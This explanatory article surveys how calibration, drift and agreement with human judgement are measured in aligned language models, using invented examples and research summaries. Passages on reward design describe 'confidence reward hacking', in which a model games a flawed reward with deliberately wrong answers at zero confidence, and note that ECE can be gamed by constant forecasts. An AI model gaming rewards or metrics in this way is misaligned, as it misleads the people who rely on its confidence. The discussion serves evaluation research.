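# Measuring calibration, drift and agreement with human judgement in aligned AI models

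## Confidence, behaviour and the human reference

An aligned model, such as a chat assistant, is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually on human feedback, to behave as they and its users intend. To judge how far to trust such a model, researchers measure its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right), its agreement with human judgement, and its drift (how far its behaviour or calibration has changed over time).

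An invented case shows how confidence, behaviour and the human reference fit together. An insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about their cover and attaches a probability to each answer. In one month it marks 500 answers as 90% certain, and the insurer's reviewers reject 100 of them (20%). Three months later, the provider has replaced the model but kept the product name, and the insurer is still relying on the old review.

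The gap between the assistant's stated confidence of 90% and the reviewers' approval rate of 80% doesn't show that the assistant was overconfident, because reviewers can reject correct answers. Suppose a lawyer checks all 500 answers against the policy documents and finds 450 correct. Then the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy exactly, and the reviewers rejected at least 50 correct answers. Their verdict is still useful because customers may react as they did, but it measures whether people accept the answers, not whether the answers are correct. Calibration and reviewer approval could also change independently in the replacement model. It might be right as often as the old model but state 99% confidence where the old one stated 90%, or it might stay calibrated while the reviewers approve fewer of its answers.

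### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator can measure the model's confidence in an answer by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, in a way that does not penalise long answers for their length. The evaluator can also ask the model for a percentage, which it generates as text. A third method is to ask the same question many times and record the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines all three measures in similar terms.

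A model's output probability, its stated confidence and the agreement among its samples can differ widely for the same answer, because they measure different things. Output probability applies to a specific wording, so a model that might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra" splits its probability among them, even though all three make the same claim. Stated confidence reflects what training taught the model to write when asked how sure it is. Agreement among samples measures only how consistently the model gives the same answer, so a misconception that it repeats every time scores 100%.

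The output probability also depends heavily on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the context in which they measured its probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while with the original prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers can therefore make a model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the context used. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context also reversed whether the stated percentage or the output probability looked better calibrated, as judged by expected calibration error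 (the average gap between confidence and accuracy).

The percentages that models state can also be unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked plainly for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Some models do better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to two models from different families. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, scoring 0.956 and 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the extra samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These seventeen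 errors are a very small sample, however. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same fixed answers in equivalent words, the stated confidence shifted enough to change between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a cut-off of 0.8.

The ranking of confidence sources changes on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the sources on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples tracked correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, though with so few questions the difference could be chance. On competition mathematics, stated confidence was close to useless. The researchers could extract a figure in only 3 of 50 cases, and it barely varied from 0.92. No source was best across these tests, so a calibration result means little to readers who don't know which source the evaluator used and how they read it.

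### What stands in for human judgement

Evaluators also have to choose the reference they use to judge whether an answer is right, and each kind of reference depends on an assumption.

Scoring against a verified answer assumes that the question has one right answer and that the answer key contains it. This assumption is less safe for difficult material. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used expert-level benchmark. They passed 668 unchanged, found that 1,143 needed repair, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. (The auditors work for Alibaba, which builds its own models.) Faulty keys also distort calibration, because a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. Rabanser,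 Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, saw this in a simulated customer-service benchmark where an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the 26 clean tasks, calibration was among the measures that improved most. Only the model's own errors should count against it, so *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates them from errors in the benchmark and errors by the grader, which may fail to recognise a correct formula in an unfamiliar form.

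When there is no answer key, evaluators often ask several people and take the majority vote. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) considers this reasonable for questions on which people agree, such as the capital of Italy, but often unreasonable for whether a comment is toxic. A majority vote treats the minority as mistaken. It also tends to make the model look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) held the texts, the instructions and the models' outputs fixed, so differences in agreement could not come from improvements in the models. The models still generally agreed more closely with the label chosen by at least two of three human coders than with individual coders.

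A majority label also does not show how hard an item was to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An AI grader giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 for agreement with the human label on the unanimous turns and 0.80 on those where three or four of the five agreed.

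An evaluation can keep every human vote instead of only the majority label. The human label distribution is the share of judges who choose each answer to an item. If six people in ten call a comment toxic and four do not, the reference is 60/40, and a model that puts 60% on "toxic" matches it exactly. Scored against the majority label, the same model would appear underconfident. Scoring against the distribution requires a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, rather than a right-or-wrong mark.

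This choice assumes that the spread reflects real differences of judgement and isn't mostly carelessness. Plank distinguishes plausible variation from errors such as slips of attention, and admits that telling them apart is an open problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models each judge's response as a personal reading of the item plus random error. Assuming one shared truth is a fair simplification only when the personal readings coincide. Pavlovic (2025) points out in *Understanding Model Calibration* that estimating the distribution accurately also requires many judges per item, which most datasets don't have.

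Expert judgement settles some cases but not all. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers from AI models met set medical criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as unusual strictness, explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion in use explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The median case had two graders, so a label often rested on just two opinions, and a third physician could have changed it.

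Finally, an AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers after its builders have tuned it to human ratings or selected it for agreement with them. Using one is cheap, but it relies on the assumption that agreement on the checked sample carries over to everything else. The more careful projects test this assumption. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared its judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 held-out decisions, and the judge scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, where 1 is perfect.

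Weaknesses in the human reference also carry over to an AI judge validated against it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments. The usual procedure picks the judge that best matches a single aggregated label. The judge it picked performed 34% worse than the one they picked by allowing for several reasonable ratings of the same comment. They attribute the gap to raters having to choose one answer even when they find both "yes" and "no" defensible, because people and models make that choice differently.

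### Relying, checking and re-testing

In everyday use, these measures help people decide how much supervision a model needs. Rabanser and colleagues say a user can act on an output, verify it, or defer to someone else. The insurer might send answers with confidence above 95% straight to customers and pass the others to a clerk. For that rule to work, answers given 95% confidence have to be right about 95% of the time, and the wrong answers have to fall mostly below the threshold. This second property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. Agreement with people matters most where no answer key exists, as with tone or fairness, and a manager has to decide when staff should override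 the assistant.

The measures also help show whether last quarter's test results still apply. Drift is always relative to a baseline, which is an earlier version, period or set of answers. In an illustration from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), three successive versions of a model correctly recommend calling urgently for medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

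The choice of baseline can considerably change the measured effect of training. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model further on subtly harmful medical advice. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests and the retrained model refused 62.3%, a fall of about 25 points. But further training on *correct* medical advice also lowered refusals, to 78.6%, and against that baseline the harmful content accounts for about 16 points. Kaplan uses the second comparison to isolate the effect of the harmful material, but a company deciding whether to deploy the model would care more about the first. The test had only 35 questions, so the gap between the two baselines is within the noise.

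Outsiders often cannot tell whether their baseline still describes the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, from an alias, which is a name the provider can redirect to newer versions. All nine providers in their sample offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently referred to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one that had been safety-tested.

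*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 likely changes of this kind, found through hourly checks on 189 commercial access points over more than four months. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to users with delusional ideas, and found that its behaviour had reversed since a benchmark project tested it through the same access point two months earlier.

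### One assistant, several verdicts

Calibration, agreement, stability and safety are logically independent, so we can't infer anything about the others from a good result on one. In another invented example, all four diverge at once.

A pharmacy chain tests an assistant on 100 questions about first aid and medicines. The assistant states 80% confidence in every answer, and 80 answers are right, so it is calibrated. It wrongly tells people with nosebleeds to tilt their head back (they should lean forward), but eight of the ten customers on the review panel grew up with the same advice and approve. It gives the same answer in January and in June. Its 80 correct answers include an accurate reply to someone who asked how to secretly sedate a dinner guest. Good calibration doesn't make that reply safer and, if anything, makes it more useful to the person asking.

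In July, an update corrects the nosebleed advice and makes the assistant refuse the question about the guest. Calibration barely changes, with 80 of 99 answers correct. Agreement with the panel on nosebleeds falls from eight in ten to two in ten, and any comparison with the June baseline shows two changes. These improvements make the assistant look worse on agreement and stability.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Among the 15 models they tested, newer ones were generally better calibrated and broke fewer of the rules set for them, but they still often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on the next.

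## Measuring how far confidence departs from accuracy

A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, whether 55%, 70% or 99%. As a formula:

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

A model whose average confidence and accuracy are both 78% is still miscalibrated if it is right less often than its confidence implies when nearly certain, and more often when doubtful. The definition ignores the probabilities of the options the model ranked lower. Pavlovic describes two image classifiers that give "no creature" the same probability but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car ought to treat those outputs differently. Stricter definitions require every option's probability to be right, but the common measures score only the chosen answer.

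Take an invented test of 1,000 answers in which a model uses just two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 10 points too confident |
| 60% | 400 | 260 | 65% | 5 points too doubtful |

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

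For the invented test, the weighted average gap is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Maximum calibration error keeps only the largest gap, 0.10. It is useful when poor calibration in one confidence range could do serious damage, but a group of only three answers can determine the result. Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the same test, it is √(0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05²), or about 0.084.

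None of these figures shows the direction of the error. An ECE of 0.08 could come from a model that is always overconfident, always underconfident or, as here, sometimes one and sometimes the other.

### How bins and sample size change the estimate

Confidence figures can take hundreds of values, so evaluators sort answers into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

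Wide bins hide calibration errors. If an evaluator puts all 1,000 answers in the hypothetical example into one bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, so ECE is 0.04. It drops from 0.08 even though the model hasn't changed, because underconfidence at 60% now offsets part of the overconfidence at 90%.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few answers, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and observed accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to ten answers. The number right will vary around eight, and the gap will average almost 10 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, it will average about 1 point. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance errors add up across bins instead of cancelling.

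In Pavlovic's toy example of nine predictions, the ECE is 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten. The ten-bin figure rises to 0.236 if the one prediction made at exactly 70% confidence goes into the higher of the two bins it borders.

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias in binned calibration error by simulation. They built a model that was perfectly calibrated by construction, drew 200 answers from it, computed the binned error with 15 bins, and repeated this a million times. The estimates were systematically well above the true value of zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so small differences between two well-calibrated models are the least reliable. The best number of bins grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the true pattern of miscalibration, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

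The standard measure can lead to bad decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose among methods for correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers, and they chose the best method for three of them. With their own variant, they chose the best method for seven. The variant puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from one bin to the next.

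Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a trained classifier. For the ordinary ECE, the classifier only has to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each point, and its mistakes have little effect on the estimate where the model is nearly calibrated. But *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the squared version of the error from a finite sample without assumptions. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the binning rule. It also helps to know what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test of the same size.

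### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is computed without bins, and a lower score is better. The evaluator codes a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence, and averages the squares over all answers. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. In the invented test, the squared differences add up to 102 for the 600 answers at 90% and 92 for the 400 at 60%, so the score is 194 ÷ 1,000 = 0.194.

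That number is hard to interpret alone. In 1973 Murphy split it into parts, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains the idea behind the split. For the invented test:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty
0.194 = 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924

Outcome uncertainty is accuracy times error rate, here 0.74 × 0.26. A forecaster who knew only that 74% of the answers were right, and so gave each answer a 74% chance of being right, would get this score. Outcome uncertainty is highest when half the answers are right.

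Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05², which is the square of the earlier root-mean-square error.

Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy. The groups were right 80% and 65% of the time, against 74% overall, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. It is subtracted because separating better answers from worse ones lowers the score. Miscalibration raises the model's score by more than resolution lowers it, so the model does slightly worse than the forecaster who always gives 74%. If the model had stated 80% and 65% for the two groups, it would have scored 0.187.

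The sum is exact here because all the answers in a group share one confidence value. If their values differed, grouping them would be binning again, with the same problems. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gets an exact split another way, by correcting the forecasts with isotonic regression and comparing the scores before and after.

The Brier score was designed for weather forecasting, where forecasters predicting the same events face the same outcome uncertainty. Language models give different answers to the same questions, so their outcome uncertainty differs. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, despite having no resolution. Much of the difference between two models' Brier scores can therefore come from accuracy.

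### Scores that reward honest probabilities

When Brier proposed his score, he remarked that forecasters could not "game" it, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts. The algebra is short. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p, so any misstatement makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it penalises false certainty much more heavily. A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic rule.

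Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper scoring rules. One is the average distance between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster whose answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a distance of 0.42 by honestly stating 70%, but only 0.30 by claiming 100%. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, so forecasters can manipulate it. The Brier score's three-part split extends to every proper score, a result that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to Bröcker.

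### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The invented test has 740 right answers and 260 wrong ones, which makes 192,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 67,200 pairs and the wrong answer in 31,200, and the other 94,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (67,200 + 47,000) ÷ 192,400, or about 0.59, which is weak.

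Nearly half of those pairs are ties because the model used only two confidence values. Language models that state a percentage often favour a few round numbers, so how ties are handled can matter a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher. They describe it as equivalent to AUROC, which is true when there are no ties. Applied literally to the invented test, the printed formula would give 0.35.

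AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model could halve every figure it states and keep the same score. A good ranking is enough for some purposes. Rabanser and colleagues mention a team that lets an agent act alone on the half of its outputs it is most confident about and sends the rest to people. That team doesn't need calibration, but a team using a fixed cut-off, like the insurer's 95%, needs calibration as well as a good ranking.

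### What alignment training does to calibration

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration through pretraining and alignment training. A consensus soon formed, summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), that pretrained models generally predict the next token with well-calibrated probabilities, and that later training on examples and human feedback significantly degrades this calibration.

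*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several model families on 22,267 factual queries before and after alignment training. ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The unaligned models mostly gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, so each made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors (0.2% to 0.5% of the queries). After alignment, the models often assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to invented facts. These are output probabilities from fairly small open models, so they don't directly show how confident a commercial assistant will say it is when asked.

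One cause of overconfidence is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in 52% of cases on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always writes A is right in 60%. Training therefore pushes the output probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a right-or-wrong reward is not a proper scoring rule, so overconfidence is the expected result.

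Optimising a model for human preferences can concentrate probability on one favoured answer at the expense of others that may be correct, an effect known as preference collapse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training a model for benchmark scores encourages it to guess.

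Alignment does not always start from a well-calibrated model, though. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested a range of models on mathematical reasoning, and all had an ECE above 0.3 before any further reinforcement learning. That training raised their confidence and made the overconfidence worse.

### Correcting confidence after training

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by one number, the temperature T, before converting them back:

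adjusted probabilities = softmax(raw scores ÷ T)

Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The evaluator picks the temperature using a separate set of labelled answers, usually by minimising the logarithmic score.

A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, and the invented test has both. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers 90% to 80%, as it should, but it also lowers 60% to 56%, when that should have risen to 65%. ECE still falls from 0.08 to about 0.035, even though the gap in the second group grows from 5 points to about 9.

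Isotonic regression handles this case better. It sorts the answers by confidence and replaces each confidence figure with the observed accuracy, while requiring that the new figures never fall as the original confidence rises. If a more confident group turns out less accurate than the group below it, the method merges the two. With the invented figures, it maps 90% to 80% and 60% to 65%, and the Brier score falls from 0.194 to 0.187. Had the 60% group been right 85% of the time, the method would have merged the two groups at 82%, and the model's confidence would no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. The method's flexibility also makes it more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

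Neither repair makes a model's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the invented test, AUROC is 0.59 before and after both repairs. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) stress in *JUCAL* that standard corrections cannot change which inputs a model is more uncertain about, so a classifier can be calibrated on average but still overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. Their alternative needs several separately trained models, and uses one setting for each model's own uncertainty and another for the disagreement between models.

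Blending a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version can also recover some of the calibration lost in alignment. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) consistently found blends that did so without reducing accuracy. Blending may weaken other effects of alignment training, so a developer would want to repeat the safety tests.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

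A more ambitious approach changes the reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence c, and the trainer pays for correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this design, called RLCR, to Damani and colleagues at MIT. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The reward is highest when the model states p as its confidence. It then equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

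If the trainer uses the Brier penalty without a reward for correctness, a model can get the maximum reward by giving obviously wrong answers at 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score creates a similar loophole even when correctness is rewarded. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given honestly at 30% confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0. Under RLCR, the honest answer has the higher expected reward, at 0.09. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls exploiting such loopholes confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and sets out conditions that rule it out.

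Trainers can apply the same principle to output probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward for models that choose among fixed options. The reward is 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that choice. A right choice made at 99% therefore gets a reward of 0.01, and a wrong one made at 90% gets −0.9. On average, training on this reward moves the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score.

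A sound reward doesn't guarantee good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning of this kind learns only from the answers a model produces. If the model never writes "55%", training can never reward that answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found this effect on coding tasks, where models gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers, even when trained explicitly for calibration. It replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly, and reports that accuracy and calibration both improved in the two domains it tested.

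Researchers still disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods for training calibration and accuracy together could not fix overconfidence without noticeably hurting performance. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), whose method rewards a model according to its own token probabilities, reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy. But its tests were mostly school-level mathematics and commonsense questions, which are easy by current standards.

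### Calibration in agents that carry out tasks

Most of this evidence concerns single answers, but Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which use tools over many steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 from tau-bench, the airline customer-service simulation with the faulty answer key. The 26 were the tau-bench tasks that had passed an audit. Each model attempted each task five times.

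After each task, the researchers showed the model the full record of its attempt and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because commercial models don't generally expose their internal probabilities, so it is the one most users could apply. If the reply contained no usable number, they estimated one from the errors made during the run. They then computed ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, reversing ECE and Brier so that higher is better. The Brier score is also part of their overall reliability score.

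Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 15 models that was consistently underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that alignment training is getting better at restraining overconfidence. That would mean the damage measured in *The Alignment Paradox* is avoidable, but Rabanser's team compared finished products and could not isolate the effect of training.

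Discrimination did not improve consistently. On GAIA it stagnated or got worse, so newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall but no better at identifying the tasks they had failed. On tau-bench it generally improved, but from a very low starting point. For most models on tau-bench, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping runs at random did. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, a handful of failures can change these figures a lot.

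Tau-bench's faulty answer key made agents look more overconfident than they were, and the invented test shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose the key was wrong about 60 of the 120 answers marked wrong at 90% confidence. The true accuracy of that group would be 540 out of 600, or 90%, which matches its confidence. Faulty keys can't be the whole explanation, however, because Rabanser and colleagues still describe severe overconfidence on tau-bench.

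### From answers to conduct

A model can also make claims about its own behaviour, and an evaluator can check those. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with the choices they made. For the self-report, each model rated its agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether it encourages users to do small favours for others. For behaviour, it faced 17 scenarios three times each and had to pick a selfish or an altruistic option, for example keeping $100 or donating it. The measure is a simple difference:

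Calibration Gap = self-reported altruism − share of altruistic choices

The models' average self-reported altruism, rescaled to 0–100%, was 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, a gap of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7). Self-reports exceeded the rate of altruistic choices by more than 5 points in 18 of the 24 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-report of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-report was slightly lower than its rate of altruistic choices (81% against 85%), and Llama 3.1 8B's was 17 points lower.

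When calibration is applied to answers, a confidence of 77.5% is a prediction that a given kind of event will happen 77.5% of the time. The self-report of 77.5% comes instead from an average rating of 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts with the formula (rating − 1) ÷ 6. Someone who "mostly agrees" that generosity matters has not predicted how often they will give away $100, so the gap between self-report and behaviour does not measure calibration in that sense. Dividing the rating by 7 would have produced 81% and a wider gap, and the data don't show which conversion is right.

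The questions also don't match the choices, because the statements concern how the model advises users and what it values, while the scenarios ask it to advise a friend. Andric chose that framing to reduce hedging. The 65.6% also partly reflects the removal of a balanced third option, which every model chose every time in a pilot.

The gap also compares two averages, such as the invented model's average confidence of 78% and its accuracy of 74%, so it can't show whether a model's claims are more accurate for some kinds of choice than for others. It is noisy for individual models too. With 51 choices, the standard error is about 7 points even if every choice were independent, which is more than the 5-point margin Andric proposes for calling a model well calibrated. The average over 24 models is much more precise, and it supports the narrower conclusion that a model's general description of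 its values is a poor substitute for observing what it chooses. Models that claimed to be more altruistic tended to make more altruistic choices, but the correlation of 0.36 was weak and could be due to chance.

Andric recommends that future tests ask models to predict their own behaviour, which comes closer to measuring real calibration. An evaluator could describe a type of choice, ask the model how likely it is to take the altruistic option, and then count how often it does. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC would all apply as usual. A model that gave a 90% probability of choosing selfishly, and chose selfishly 90% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated.

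## How an uninformative model can score as well calibrated

The invented test had 1,000 answers, 740 of them right. The table below uses the same answers and changes only their stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 600 answers, 60% for 400 (the original model) | 0.08 | 0.1940 | 0.59 |
| 78% for every answer | 0.04 | 0.1940 | 0.50 |
| 74% for every answer | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.50 |
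| 80% for the 600, 65% for the 400 | 0 | 0.1870 | 0.59 |

A model that always states 74% has an ECE of 0, because its only confidence level matches its overall accuracy. A model that correctly states 80% for one group and 65% for the other also has an ECE of 0. ECE compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, so it doesn't measure whether a model distinguishes the groups. The Brier score is affected by this, and is 0.0054 lower for the model that does.

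The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers. Suppose the insurer pays £1 for a clerk to check an answer and loses £4 when a wrong one reaches a customer. Checking is worthwhile unless the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model gives all 1,000 answers 74% confidence, the insurer checks them all and pays £1,000. If it gives 600 answers 80% and the other 400 65%, the insurer sends the 600 unchecked and checks the 400. The 120 wrong answers among the 600 cost £480 and the checks cost £400, for a total of £880.

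Real models can behave much like the constant forecaster without anyone intending it. The small instruction-tuned models described earlier output a near-maximum percentage more than 90% of the time. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer has an ECE of 0.21 on a test where it gets 74% right and 0.01 on an easier test where it gets 94% right, though on both tests its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rising accuracy could therefore explain part of the better calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found in newer agents, whose discrimination on GAIA did not improve.

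### When honest probabilities score worse

On a finite test, a forecaster that always gives the same probability can score as better calibrated than one that gives the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with many independent answers, each with its own chance of being right, drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3.

An honest forecaster reports each of these chances exactly. No two reports are the same, so each answer forms its own group, with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is at least 1/3 for every answer and averages about 0.48. A forecaster who says 50% every time puts all the answers in one group, where the only error comes from random variation. With 1,000 answers, the expected ECE is about 0.013. A forecaster who always says 51% is miscalibrated, but the expected ECE is still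 only about 0.015.

Sorting the reports into bins shrinks the honest forecaster's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. With the usual 15 equal-width bins, the honest reports fall into five bins of about 200 answers each, and the expected ECE is about 0.028, roughly twice the constant forecaster's. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that in a similar example with *n* answers and *m* bins, the honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/n) and the constant forecaster's is of order 1/√n.

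Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never raises its ECE. This holds for every set of reports and outcomes, not only on average, because ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, while a constant report lets positive and negative gaps cancel first. The same is true of binned ECE and of two measures designed to avoid its sudden jumps, the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration.

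If the original model in the table stated its average confidence of 78% for every answer, its ECE would halve without any knowledge of which answers are right. Its Brier score would stay at 0.194 because, in the three-part split of that score, the fall in miscalibration from 0.007 to 0.0016 exactly offsets the fall in resolution from 0.0054 to 0. An evaluator who reports only the miscalibration part would therefore record an improvement that the whole score does not show.

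### Cancelling earlier errors with later forecasts

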